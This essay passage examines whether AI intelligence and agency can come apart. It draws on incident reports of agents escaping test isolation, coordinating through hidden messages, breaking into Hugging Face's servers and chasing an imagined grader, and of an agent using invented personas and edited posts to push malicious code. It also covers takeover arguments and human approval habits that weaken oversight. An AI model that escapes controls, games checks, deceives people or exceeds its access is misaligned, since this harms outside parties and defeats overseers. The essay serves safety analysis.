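Suppose two models each fail an average of two out of ten software tests. The first always fails the same two, so all its error is systematic and its incoherence is 0. The second has a 20 per cent chance of failing each test. Its squared bias is 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 and its variance is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so its incoherence is 1.6 / (0.4 + 1.6) = 0.8.

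The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exams, software repairs and questions about AI safety. As the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, their errors became more random. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers split the answers to each exam question into a shorter and a longer half, accuracy was similar, but the longer half was more incoherent.

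The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as random as those of smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that added size improved their ability to learn the correct target faster than their ability to move towards it consistently.

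These results count against the idea that more intelligent models automatically pursue goals more coherently. But the incoherence measure describes what kind of errors remain, not how many. If a model fails each test at random 20 per cent of the time, its incoherence is 0.8. If it improves and fails each test only 1 per cent of the time, its incoherence rises to 0.99, even though users would find it more dependable. Models can now finish much longer jobs than they could at the time of those experiments, which would hardly be possible if they hadn't become better at staying on task.

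Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are also limited to tasks with clear right answers, and they don't believe that training had rewarded the wrong thing. If it had, a more capable model might pursue the wrong goal more consistently, and most of its errors could then be systematic rather than random. Averaging several answers reduced the random errors, but an agent often can't do this because it can't undo an action and try again.

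The hot mess results don't contradict *Utility Engineering*. A model can choose between two outcomes by answering with a single letter, while repairing software takes many actions, each of which can add another error. A model can therefore rank outcomes very consistently and still behave erratically over a long job.

### What a correlation between commercial models can show

On most benchmarks, intelligence and success at agentic tasks have clearly risen together. This correlation is much more useful for forecasting than for explaining why they rise together. If companies continue developing models as they have, the next model that is better at mathematics will probably also be better at running a long project.

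Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance at everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but companies pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Suppose every company doubles its spending each year and splits it evenly between exam-style problems and practice for agents. Scores on both will rise even if training on one doesn't help the other, and a chart of the released models will look much the same as in a deep world.

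The choice of models also matters, because these analyses cover general-purpose models. They leave out AlphaFold, which can't take the tests. If a company decided never to train its best model as an agent, that model would add a very different point to the chart. There may be no such point because companies build what sells, not because such a model is impossible.

Controlled training experiments would provide better evidence. Researchers could take copies of one pretrained model, train some on mathematics and others on long computer tasks, and leave the rest unchanged. They could then test each copy's ability and how much of that ability it uses when pursuing a goal. If training on mathematics alone made the copies more goal-directed, that would be evidence that intelligence and agency are linked in the way these models learn. If their goal-directedness stayed the same, the correlation across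 commercial models would look more like a result of companies' choices.

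## Do today's AI agents have goals of their own?

Tests of goal-directedness mostly measure how well a model pursues a goal that researchers gave it, so they provide little evidence about whether it has goals of its own. Two incidents in July 2026 are better evidence because in both, AI agents did things nobody had asked for.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a particular program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, on isolated computers with no internet access. The test was very hard, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident.

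OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were stuck then found a way to leave messages for one another and a way onto the internet. They searched other companies' computers for anything that might help them with the test, and over several days they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network before its security staff discovered them on 19 July. METR (2026), which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through these messages.

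The agents' only assignment was the test. Nobody told them to communicate, go online or attack another company. Most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checks whether an agent found the flag by the intended route, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so this work did not improve their scores.

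It is therefore hard to say what goal these agents had. They would have finished days earlier if they had only wanted the flag, and they wouldn't have cheated if they had wanted to do the task as set. The goal that best predicts their behaviour is satisfying the grader as they wrongly imagined it. That goal wasn't in their instructions and probably came from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever precedes a high score. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced searching for hidden files and test code, which became more common during the run.

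Some agents went further and stopped reasoning about their own task. They began collecting access and information that might help the group, which they called a "swarm". One agent recognised that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Others read the messages and refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

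### The attack on a software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and allowed internet access, so no agent had to break out of the test environment to get online.

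In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

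AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor told it not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic found that the model had stayed on its assigned task throughout and had no goals of its own. It had attacked the project because it wrongly assumed that the code belonged to the network it had to enter.

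Anthropic also replayed the incident with changes to the model's own notes. The model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays when the notes contained no warning, and in 13 per cent when they warned that its actions could harm real people. But once an attack was under way, the model stopped it in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent if the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real.

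Warnings were less effective in AISI's replays than in the other set. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't lower the attack rate, and evidence that the attack would cause real harm didn't change its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it frequently concluded, on poor grounds, that the people were part of a simulation. The Indian Express adds that it never wrongly concluded that its targets were real. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", because the errors favoured continuing the attack.

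### Very thorough instruments

An essay in Social Europe uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that AI agents have no real agency. Its author defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. Many of the tasks in OpenAI's test were impossible as set. The author thinks real agents would have questioned such absurd tasks and probably refused them, or broken out to be free, whereas these agents did so to complete their assignment more thoroughly.

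The essay is right that most of the agents' behaviour served the test. But it also says they remained wholly focused on the goals people had set, which doesn't fit OpenAI's finding that some abandoned their own task for the group's aims. The point about freedom also assumes too much. Animals dislike captivity because it keeps them from things they want elsewhere. But a machine whose own deepest goal was to prove theorems might be content in a sealed room with a computer.

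The agents that refused are a more serious difficulty, since refusal is the author's test. The essay attributes the refusals to statistical variation, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. This makes the test stricter, since a system now has to refuse consistently, and many people wouldn't pass. In one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were the strongest electric shocks available, because an experimenter told them to. In another version, two supposed fellow volunteers refused first, and only 4 of 40 went that far. Whether the volunteers refused depended partly on the situation, but few people would conclude that they had no values.

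Still, researchers can run a model repeatedly from an identical starting point, which they can't do with a human volunteer. If the model refuses in only some of those runs, it can't be very firmly committed to the value behind the refusal. Small changes in a model's surroundings can also greatly affect its behavior. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal scaffold and standing instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

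The author anticipates the objection that people also carry out absurd or harmful orders, and replies that a person who obeys has to overcome something, such as their own judgement or discomfort, whereas these systems "have nothing to overcome". The experiments with Mythos 5 make this doubtful. If nothing in the model opposed the attack, the warning in Anthropic's replays would not have reduced the rate of attack from 83 to 13 per cent, and the model would not have needed to conclude, falsely, that its victims were simulated. Training had apparently given it tendencies both to finish tasks and to avoid hurting people, and the two conflicted.

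That conflict needn't involve anything like human discomfort. Training may have strengthened reasoning that let the model continue because it came before high scores more often than reasoning that made it stop. The experiments also show why an agent's own words are poor evidence about its goals. The essay reports that some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to produce information for the others, and that the agents called this a sacrifice. The author reasonably discounts the word, since the models had learned to talk like people. For the same reason, we should also give little weight to an agent's statement that it is only trying to solve its task.

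The essay gives a practical reason for denying that AI systems are agents. The author fears that people who regard them as agents may blame the systems instead of the companies that make and operate them. But a company can be responsible for an agent's actions. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, and dog owners for bites, although employees and dogs are both agents.

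### Sub-goals that nobody assigned

Other researchers care less about where the final goal came from. Bengio and colleagues measure agency by intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of available actions, none of which depends on who chose the goal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned that a system able to set its own sub-goals will soon find that more control helps with nearly all of them. On this view, people should already worry about an agent that invents false identities because its first plan failed.

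The agents in both incidents clearly pass the behavioural test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the system that held the messages, agents found another way to leave messages. The Mythos 5 agent considered adopting yet another identity after the maintainer rejected the malicious code.

A sub-goal is the agent's own only in a limited sense. The agent itself thought of inventing those people, but it used them only to get its code accepted. An experimenter could check this by making the sub-goal pointless. If someone had told OpenAI's agents that the grader would accept any correct flag, the agents that were attacking Hugging Face to satisfy the grader would be expected to stop. If some had continued, that would suggest the attack had become a goal in itself or served some other goal.

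OpenAI's explanation implies that many agents would have stopped. Those that had turned to helping the swarm might not have, because their new goal didn't depend on the grader. It also didn't depend on any single agent. An agent's requests stayed where others could find them after its run ended, so the group could keep pursuing an aim without the agent that proposed it.

The choice between "assigned" and "own" goals leaves out several of the goals in the Hugging Face incident:

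| Goal | Where it came from | Did OpenAI intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the program and retrieve the flag | The task | Yes |
| Satisfy the grader by any route | Probably training that rewarded high scores | No |
| Break into Hugging Face | The agents' reasoning about how to satisfy the grader | No |
| Help the swarm | Messages from other agents, and probably training in teamwork | No |

All of these are "human-set" only in a very loose sense. OpenAI created the training that led to them, but that doesn't mean it chose them, just as parents don't choose for their child to learn to lie about homework. It would be just as misleading to say the agents had formed independent ambitions, because nearly everything they did makes sense as an attempt to do well on a test or to help others do so.

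### Goals from a body that maintains itself

Some biologists and philosophers set a much higher standard. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that a system has goals of its own only if it makes and maintains itself. The technical name for this is autopoiesis, and a single living cell shows how it works:

1. The cell takes in energy and materials. Without them its structure would break down.
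2. Its chemistry uses them to make proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
3. These become working parts. Proteins fold into shape and membranes assemble, but only if conditions inside the cell are right.
4. The working parts keep the conditions right. Proteins in the membrane let nutrients in and waste out.
5. The nutrients and the stable conditions allow the cell to make more parts, and the cycle continues.

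A cell, like a candle flame, needs a constant supply of fuel. Unlike the flame, which doesn't make its own wick, the cell makes the structures that keep it going. Each part depends on other parts that it helps to produce, and if this cycle stops for long, the cell dies.

Jaeger traces goals to this cycle. A cell's activity keeps it alive, and nobody gave it that task. To stay alive, it also has to act on its surroundings, so a bacterium swims towards food and away from poison. It acts on its own behalf, even though it can't think about food.

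A computer program doesn't maintain itself in this way. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. The program doesn't build the chips it runs on, and it doesn't break down when it gives a wrong answer. People supply its instructions, its data and its measure of success, so Jaeger concludes that it always acts on someone else's behalf. A larger network wouldn't change this, because the program lacks a kind of organisation that more computation can't supply.

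Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, add the use of chance as a requirement. They argue that organisms use randomness to produce new behaviour that serves their goals. In one of their examples, when the immune system meets an unfamiliar microbe, some of its cells rapidly mutate the genes for their antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies fit best multiply. They compare choice in living things to poker rather than chess, because it is intuitive, social and impossible to predict fully.

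Reinforcement learning resembles the immune system in that a model produces varied attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. Noble and Noble argue that adding randomness to an algorithm isn't enough, because organisms harness chance at every level, from the channels in a nerve cell to interactions with other animals. This describes organisms well, but they would need a further argument to show that a system that harnesses chance at only one or two levels can't have goals.

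*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) starts from much the same biology but reaches a more worrying conclusion. Hossaini agrees that current AI systems pursue only goals that come from outside. But bacteria and slime moulds were agents long before anything on Earth was intelligent, so he thinks machines could become agents without much intelligence. In 1998, researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If such a robot could also make its own replacements, Hossaini argues, it could spread and do extensive damage, as zebra mussels do. Engineers are already working on machines that fuel themselves.

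Jaeger thinks the same step would require radical advances in materials and computer design. The two disagree about how hard it would be to build a self-maintaining machine, though they largely agree on what it would need. Noble and Noble think that if someone succeeded, the distinction between living and artificial things would collapse.

### Pursuing a goal without an organism's reasons

The biological account explains why a bacterium has a stake in what happens to it and a chess program doesn't, but it doesn't show that machines can't pursue goals. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes, choose among tasks without direct human intervention and contain models of the physical world. He denies that the purposes belong to the algorithms. The maintainer of the software project faced an opponent that changed its tactics whenever he turned it down, and knowing whether it had a metabolism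 wouldn't have helped him predict those tactics.

Suppose Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on a computer that had to earn the money for its own electricity and repairs, and shut down for good if it failed. The machine would have something at stake, and its designers might see new behaviour, such as saving money or avoiding risky jobs. But if it received AISI's challenge, it could still attack the same project in the same way. The change would give the machine a reason to keep going, but it could already pursue a goal. Jaeger would probably say that even this machine isn't a natural agent, because it still doesn't produce its own parts.

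Many human goals also have little to do with self-maintenance. A hunger striker harms their own body for a political aim, and nobody doubts that the aim is theirs. Jaeger attributes most self-sacrifice among organisms to its benefit for relatives or other members of their species, and regards suicide as a special case in which people overcome a strong instinct. Even if no animal could have a political aim unless its ancestors had needed to eat, a machine might acquire goals another way.

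Another part of Jaeger's argument now looks weak. He wrote that algorithms live in a "small world" where every problem is well defined, while organisms live in a large one where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. OpenAI's agents worked on real networks that nobody had prepared for them, found previously unknown weaknesses, and acted for days on a misleading description of the grader. They handled the ambiguity badly, but they clearly faced it. Jaeger could reply that everything still reached them as data in a fixed format. But a person working at a keyboard gets much the same data, and the agents' effects on Hugging Face were physical enough.

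Like Minai, Jaeger makes agency part of general intelligence by definition, since he includes setting one's own goals. But if intelligence means only modelling the world and solving problems, the biological account suggests that intelligence and agency are separable, because on that account the most capable problem-solving machines ever built have no agency.

### Goals from evolution and upbringing

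People don't choose all their goals either. We got hunger and sexual desire from evolution, and many of our other aims from parents, teachers and friends. If a machine's goals can't be its own because they came from outside, it seems that these goals can't be our own either.

Defenders of the biological account have a good reply, which is that natural selection has no aims for animals to serve. A hungry fox benefits from eating, and its hunger is part of the cycle that keeps it alive. When an AI agent retrieves a flag, the people running the test get the information they wanted, and the agent is no better or worse off.

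Upbringing is harder to dismiss, because parents do have aims for their children. But a goal can become a person's own even if it started as someone else's. A woman who takes over the family farm may have got that ambition entirely from her father, and we still call it hers. This seems to be because she now sustains it herself. She pursues it without being reminded, can weigh it against other things she cares about, and could give it up if the farm began to ruin her health or her marriage.

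By this standard, the tasks that people give AI agents don't usually become the agents' own goals, because a new instruction replaces the old one. OpenAI's agents could also adopt another agent's aim after reading a short message, which suggests that they were only weakly attached to their original aim.

The tendency to chase high scores is a better candidate for a goal of the agent's own. It stays in the network's settings from one task to the next, and it can defeat the stated purpose of a task. Yet the model does little to sustain it. OpenAI is now trying to train the tendency out, partly by rewarding models that stop when a task is impossible, and its account of the incident mentions no agent that tried to prevent such retraining. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were averse to having their preferences changed, but this aversion appeared only in answers to questions.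 If an agent went out of its way to protect a goal from its developers when no task required it, that would be much stronger evidence that the goal was its own.

### How the answer depends on the definition

Whether the agents of July 2026 had goals of their own depends on how much the word "own" requires:

| What a goal of one's own requires | Did these agents have one? |
|---|---|
| The system chose it, even if only as a means to an assigned goal | Yes. The false identities and the break-in at Hugging Face are examples. |
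| It guides the system across tasks, and nobody intended it | Probably. Score-seeking fits this description. |
| The system can refuse a task because of it | Sometimes, though the same model might join in on another run. |
| The system keeps it when instructions change and protects it from revision | The incidents provide no good evidence of this. |
| It comes from the system's need to maintain itself | No. |

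Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 had no goals of its own is reasonable if it refers to final goals, but the agent certainly chose sub-goals. The Social Europe essay relies on a stricter definition of having goals, under which a system must have ends that can conflict with its assignment. The experiments on Mythos 5 suggest that the agent may partly meet even this definition. Only the strictest definition in the table clearly supports Jaeger's conclusion.

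Whether these agents show that intelligence and agency are separable also depends on the definition of agency. If agency requires self-maintenance, the two are already separate, since Mythos 5 is highly intelligent and has no agency. A simple robot that fuelled and rebuilt itself would have agency but very little intelligence. If agency means choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal, whoever set it, Mythos 5 has a great deal of both.

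## Would intelligence without agency be safer, and would anyone keep it that way?

Some researchers hope to get most of the benefits of intelligent machines without building agents. This would be worth doing only if much of the danger comes from agency, and it would last only if companies and governments were willing to give up what agents can do for them.

### Where agency enters the takeover argument

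The best-known argument that AI could take control away from people relies on instrumental convergence. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system acts to achieve some final goal.
2. The goal concerns the future, so the system's later actions can affect whether it succeeds.
3. For almost any such goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
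4. The system is intelligent enough to work this out.
5. It therefore tries to get these things, even if people want to switch it off or change it.
6. It is capable enough to succeed.

Steps 4 and 6 depend on intelligence, and steps 1 and 5 on agency. A pure predictor could understand step 3. If asked what a paperclip-making machine would do when its owner reached for the off switch, it might correctly answer that the machine would try to stop the owner. But the predictor isn't trying to make paperclips, so this knowledge gives it no reason to protect itself.

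Bostrom begins his case for self-preservation by supposing an agent with a final goal that extends into the future. He adds that keeping its goal might matter more to a software agent than surviving, because an agent that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to continue. *The Resource Frame* accepts this reasoning for systems that act on final goals, but objects that many discussions apply it to anything sufficiently intelligent, including systems that only reason about goals.

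Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes agency in its first premise, which is that it will become possible and affordable to build systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The other premises are that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some will seek power, and that this will end in humanity's permanent and catastrophic loss of control. The argument would not cover a system that answered questions about power as well as a human strategist but made no plans of its own.

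Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes "almost any goal" more precise by treating an agent's goal as random, with every outcome equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Suppose that shutting down leads to one fixed outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. Nine of the ten possible favourites then require staying on, so 90 per cent of goals favour it.

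This calculation assumes an agent that always picks what its goal ranks highest. A system with no goal ranks nothing, so the 90 per cent doesn't apply to it. The result is also limited for agents. If one plan leads to control of a bank and another to control of a power station, the agent's goal may determine which kind of power is more useful. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

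Agency may be necessary but not sufficient for the takeover argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent might not pursue power even when it would be useful for a goal, and that an agent can pursue some power without trying to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

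Thorstad thinks language models may have similar scruples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how agents would act, since Claude Mythos 5 often attacked real people's software in situations where, if asked, it said that doing so would cause harm. But Thorstad is right that the argument needs a further step to get from power being useful to agents pursuing it catastrophically.

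### The risks that remain

Removing agency would block this route to catastrophe, but an intelligent system without goals could still help someone who has bad ones. A person who wanted a weapon could ask the system for a design and then build it. Even a perfectly obedient question-answering system could give its operator enormous power over everyone else.

Advice can also do unintended harm. A summary of a plan may leave out a serious drawback, and people check less carefully as they come to trust a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also warns of services that please the people they harm. A feed that selects whatever keeps users watching can be addictive and misleading without any plan to take control.

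A system that only gives advice can still have large effects when many people act on it. Navigation software only suggests routes, but thousands of drivers follow them and change the traffic for everyone else. If the software gives each driver the route that looks quickest for that driver, all of their trips can end up slower.

A user or a program can also turn the system into an agent. The system itself may advise this, as in Veedrac's story about paperclips. One reason, according to *Tools want to become agents*, is that the AI itself is one of the most useful resources its user has.

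These are serious risks, but most of them depend on people who could be stopped or change their minds. An intelligent system without agency wouldn't itself resist the people trying to stop it. This advantage shrinks as users hand over more decisions to the system.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. As an alternative, he proposed tool AI, which gives people information or plans but doesn't act on them itself. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique.

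Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, gives each a score for such things as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can ask for another route or ignore them all. Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get the driver to go anywhere. The difference from an agent comes after the calculation:

```
both:   find the action that scores best, given the data
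tool:   show the action, its likely effects and other good options
agent:  carry out the action
```

If programmers can separate a program's calculations from the step of acting on them, they can choose the tool version. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all existing software, and that we should picture general AI as a tool by default. He also suspected, with little confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before carrying any out.

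Karnofsky answered several objections. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to a person. A tool could help improve its own design for a fixed number of rounds, after which the process would stop and produce a new tool. If people built agents anyway in a race for power, he thought those people would probably ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

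### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that both parts of a planning tool are harder to make safe than they sound.

The calculation can't score every possible action, because hard problems have too many. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that made better plans than people would have to do this kind of research itself, inventing methods and writing programs. Much of the difficulty of building a safe agent would therefore also arise inside the tool.

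Displaying the plan is even harder. Google Maps can draw a line on a map, but a plan for curing a disease might run to thousands of pages, so the system would need a standard for choosing what to tell the user. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide in despair. The suicide makes the reply true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

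Drexler's way around this problem is a system that estimates what would happen if the patient chose each treatment, without selecting its advice for its effect on the patient's choice. Scientist AI separates forecasts from choices in a similar way. The example therefore shows that developers can build a manipulative adviser by rewarding the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that every adviser must manipulate. Drexler accepts that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

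Yudkowsky also doubted that human approval would add much safety when people couldn't check the machine's answer. If a machine outputs a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, a doctor can't confirm that it will work by reading the sequence. Laboratory tests would help, but they take time, and some plans can't be tested safely.

He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without waiting for a person to approve. People notice the programs that give advice, but much of the software they rely on acts by itself. This was a good reason to expect demand for AI that does the same, though it doesn't show that a general tool AI is impossible.

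### Gwern's case for agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, argues that agents will beat tools in the market and also become more intelligent.

The economic part relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Suppose a machine needs 50 minutes to do a job and a person needs another 10 to check it:

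| Speed of the machine | Machine's time | Person's time | Person's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 17% |
| 10 times faster | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 67% |
| 100 times faster | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 95% |

The job still takes at least 10 minutes, however fast the machine becomes. A company that removes the check can work about 20 times as fast as one that keeps it. In high-speed share trading, where microseconds matter, even a very short wait for a human would make a system useless.

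People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch mistakes, but later, players mainly chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games. But chess has an agreed goal. When people decide where a city should build a road, they can't leave the judgement to a more capable computer, because they disagree about what the road is for.

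Gwern's technical argument is that choosing actions also helps a system learn. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500, see whether the material melts, and halve the remaining range every time. Ten tests narrow the answer to about one degree. If it tested random temperatures instead, it would need on the order of a thousand tests for similar precision.

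A neural network can similarly benefit from choosing which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. Gwern adds a short proof that the best possible agent must perform at least as well as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer.

The proof allows a tie, and it doesn't show that training an agent is the best use of a limited budget. Gwern also defines actions very broadly, to include attention, the method by which a language model gives more weight to some words than others. Even a model trained only to predict text uses attention. A short fixed program could choose the temperatures in the melting test. These examples show that selecting information is valuable, but most don't require a system that pursues goals in the world. The argument is stronger for experiments that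 nobody has run.

### Drexler's services

In his 2019 report, Drexler accepts that people will want AI to do things but denies that they need one unified agent to do all of them. Separate systems could drive cars, prove theorems or care for patients, and other systems could develop new services when people asked for them. Some of the services would be agents, but with limited jobs.

Drexler argues that instrumental convergence is also weaker in systems with limited jobs. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and gaining money or surviving until next year wouldn't help it do that. A more intelligent translator could have the same limited goal. The orthogonality thesis supports this, because it holds that great intelligence can serve almost any goal, including a small one.

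He answers Gwern's argument about learning by saying that the system that gains experience need not be the one that learns from it. Self-driving cars can send their data to a central team, which trains and tests new software before installing it in every car. A thousand cars collect experience a thousand times as fast as one, and no car has to redesign itself.

*The Resource Frame* extends this to large projects with what Drexler calls a structured agency architecture. For a railway, for instance, some systems would propose routes and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan. Further systems would each carry out part of it with a fixed budget and limited authority, while others monitored the results. Each system could be extremely intelligent. Drexler expects that many different critics would make it hard for the systems to collude to deceive people, since a single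 honest critic could expose the deception.

Even a small goal can lead to large actions. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's observation that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might try to turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that practical tasks also have limits on time and cost, which make this wasteful. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also had a narrow task, and they spent days collecting unauthorised access. A task is bounded in Drexler's sense only if something actually limits the time and resources a system spends on it.

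Drexler doesn't claim that his approach would remove the danger. Advanced services would make it easier to build a powerful unified agent, and he expects someone to build one unless others prevent it. Groups of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Agents are now ordinary commercial products, as Yudkowsky and Gwern expected. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business use of its API involved handing tasks over to Claude rather than working through them with it. In February 2026 it found that software engineering made up nearly half of agent activity on the API.

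Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example, still shows drivers the way, but it has an agentic rival in Waymo, which has the same parent company. Waymo's cars also do the driving, and by February 2026 they were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Gwern had written that people really want to arrive without having to drive, not to get good directions.

But tools haven't disappeared, and they can be valuable without taking actions. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use up to mid-2025, users asked for information or advice in about half of their messages. In another 40 per cent they asked for a piece of work, most often writing, which they could read before deciding whether to use it. More than three million researchers have used AlphaFold. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecasting system since February 2025, and reported that it beat the centre's physics-based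 model by up to 20 per cent on some measures.

Karnofsky was therefore right that very capable AI could be useful as a tool, but wrong to expect software to remain a tool by default. Drexler's record is also mixed. He doubted that training one system on a huge range of tasks would have a compelling advantage over combining specialised parts, yet a single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. But most agents still work on tasks that people assign, and companies often combine several models and ordinary programs in one product. This is closer to what Drexler described than to a single agent with a permanent goal.

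Developers have fairly clear incentives to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories pursue agents because customers want them and it makes business sense. *AGI isn't just a technology* calls it implausible that developers will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI. Even if ten developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35 per cent. An agreement or a law could change those odds, but if only one company holds back, its competitors can still sell agents.

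None of this settles whether intelligence and agency are separable. Tarsney thinks it is far from obvious that highly capable AI must be an agent, but likely that people will choose to make it one. Gwern's economic argument is that intelligent tools would lose customers to agents, which assumes that such tools are possible. Only the technical argument, that tools would also be less intelligent than agents, counts against separability, and sales figures can't test it.

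### Limits on time, authority and access

Developers can use the same model in products that range from only answering questions to acting without restriction. They set the amount of agency by changing how long the model may work, which decisions it may make alone, and what it can access. These limits don't change the model's knowledge or skill, though a product with less agency may accomplish less.

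Limiting how long an agent can run might disrupt little everyday use. Anthropic found that its coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, and in January 2026 only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. But the longest jobs may be among the most valuable, and they have since become more common. A limit on each run also restricts an agent less if it can leave notes for the next run, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

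Requiring a person's approval limits an agent's authority, but people soon stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. New users let it work without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that some of them were watching the work as a whole instead of checking every step. Asking for approval only before an agent spends money, deletes data or contacts a stranger would take less time and might get more careful answers.

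Limits on access can even save time. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that its agent made 84 per cent fewer requests for permission when software confined it to certain files and approved internet addresses. The agent could work freely within those boundaries because it could do less damage.

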